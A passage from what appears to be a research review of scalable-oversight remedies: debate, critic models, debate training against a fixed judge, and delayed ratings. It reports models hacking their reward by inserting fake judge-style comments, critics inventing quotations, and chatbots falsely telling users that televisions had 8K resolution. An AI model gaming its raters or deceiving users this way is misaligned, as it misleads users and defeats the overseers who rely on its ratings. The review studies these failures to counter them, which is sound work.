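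The 369 participants each judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, so it could help either a true answer or a false one. The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. The effect may be larger than in an ordinary debate, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models.

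These techniques exploited weaknesses that many people have. A debater who knew that jargon impressed a particular judge could presumably do better by using only jargon. If both debaters did this, their efforts might cancel out, but the judge would be choosing between two tailored speeches.

Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, the method raised results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Stronger judges may learn from a heated argument that would only confuse a weaker one.

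### When a critic is worth having

In a simpler arrangement than debate, one model answers and another criticises the answer. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model wrote both the answer and the critique, and the weaker one judged whether the answer was correct.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. The rate of such mistakes fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking after reading a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single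 critique gave most of the benefit.

The failed-task example shows why both conditions matter. Lying is the better strategy there unless raters detect it more than 62.5% of the time. Suppose a critic finds 80% of lies and the judge believes the critic 75% of the time. The judge then detects only 60% of lies, so lying is still slightly better. Improving either figure by a few points would make honesty the better strategy.

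Critics can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work, including a study by McAleese and colleagues, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that didn't exist. If a judge believes false criticism of honest answers, a model gains less from answering honestly.

### Training with a critic

The strongest evidence about critics in training comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the basic set-up, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. In the other, the model being trained also played a critic, which responded to the solution before the judge decided. If the judge gave the solution a reward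 of r, the critic got 1 − r.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge by adding comments to its solutions written to look like the judge's own remarks. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The reward rose, while accuracy peaked early and then fell.

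Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic had to learn alongside the model it criticised. In preliminary tests, critics that stayed fixed did about as well as no critic, or worse. Training with a critic was also slower, partly because only half of the training went into writing solutions.

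But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. When its critiques could be any length, it wrote very long ones and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. Some instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely did, because it was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

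With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the original model reply improved accuracy, although the replies were aggressive too. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate probably teaches the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Maths suits adversarial critics because a final answer is either right or wrong. A critic of personal advice would have to persuade the judge that a comforting answer was too comforting, which is partly a matter of opinion. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies adversarial critics to open-ended tasks, where checking an answer against every relevant criterion would be impractical.

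Penalising a model for behaviour that a monitor can see may teach the model to hide it, much as filtering out lies taught the booking chatbot to steer users away from booking. A critic that improves during training may find some subtler tricks that a fixed filter would miss, but the model still gains from tricks that neither the critic nor the judge detects.

### Rating after the outcome is known

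Delaying the rating can reveal faults without adversarial raters. Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess how its advice will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting the rating after the rater has seen the outcome.

The difference is in whose beliefs determine the rating. If U is how well things turn out for the user, then roughly

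immediate rating = E[U], given what the user believes after the conversation

delayed rating = E[U], given what actually happens

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making the user too optimistic, but it can raise the delayed rating only by helping the user make a better choice.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulation may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't make the predicted outcomes look better by lying.

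In the main test, a user wants to buy something with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the products' details. None of the televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the user that two of them did, while one trained on delayed ratings said that none did.

The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B both ways and had 200 people use the resulting chatbots. The usefulness score is −1 if the person buys a product without the required feature, 0 if they buy nothing, and up to 1 if they buy a suitable product at a good price.

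| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so their ratings didn't show that one of them was misleading. The raters could see the deception only after they learned whether the product met their needs.

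Delayed ratings could also reduce the reward for targeting gullible people, because a gullible buyer can still see that a television lacks 8K resolution. They help less if the harm appears after the rating. Some of Williams and colleagues' simulated users enjoyed skipping their medicine and would still have given good ratings a day later. Flattery may have no clear outcome. For example, a man who was told he was right to stop speaking to his brother may never find out what would have happened if he had called.

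On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model trained on delayed ratings scored 0.667, compared with 0.700 for immediate ratings and 0.685 before either kind of training. The effect on sycophancy therefore seems much smaller than the effect on false claims about products.

### The remedies compared

The table shows what each remedy can do about biases that most raters share, biases of particular raters and facts that raters can't see.

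| Remedy | Shared biases | Individual biases | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Doesn't remove them, and can spread flattery to people who dislike it | Removes the reward for targeting, if no cues leak | Stops selective lying to raters who don't check, but not lies that nobody can check |
| Rotation and panels | Little effect, especially with similar models | Average out, but rotation fails if the model recognises the rater | Help only if some raters can see more than others |
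| Adversarial raters | Can correct some errors, but also exploit the judge's biases | Can expose a tailored answer, but might tailor their own arguments to the judge | Can help if the critic can see the facts |

None of these experiments tested a remedy against a model that could infer who was rating it. Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but hid them from the debaters. Kenton and colleagues used a single judge, so the model had no raters to tell apart. In the one experiment where debaters received a description of their judge, they often switched to the side that seemed to suit that judge.

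Researchers could test these remedies directly with the simulated therapy users, only 2% of whom reward encouragement of harmful wishes. They could keep the profiles that reveal those users and train several small chatbots, one on users' own ratings and the others with independent raters, rotating raters or a critic. They could then repeat the experiment with subtler cues and a more capable model. If a remedy worked with the small model but failed with the more capable one, that would be evidence that better theory of mind can defeat it.
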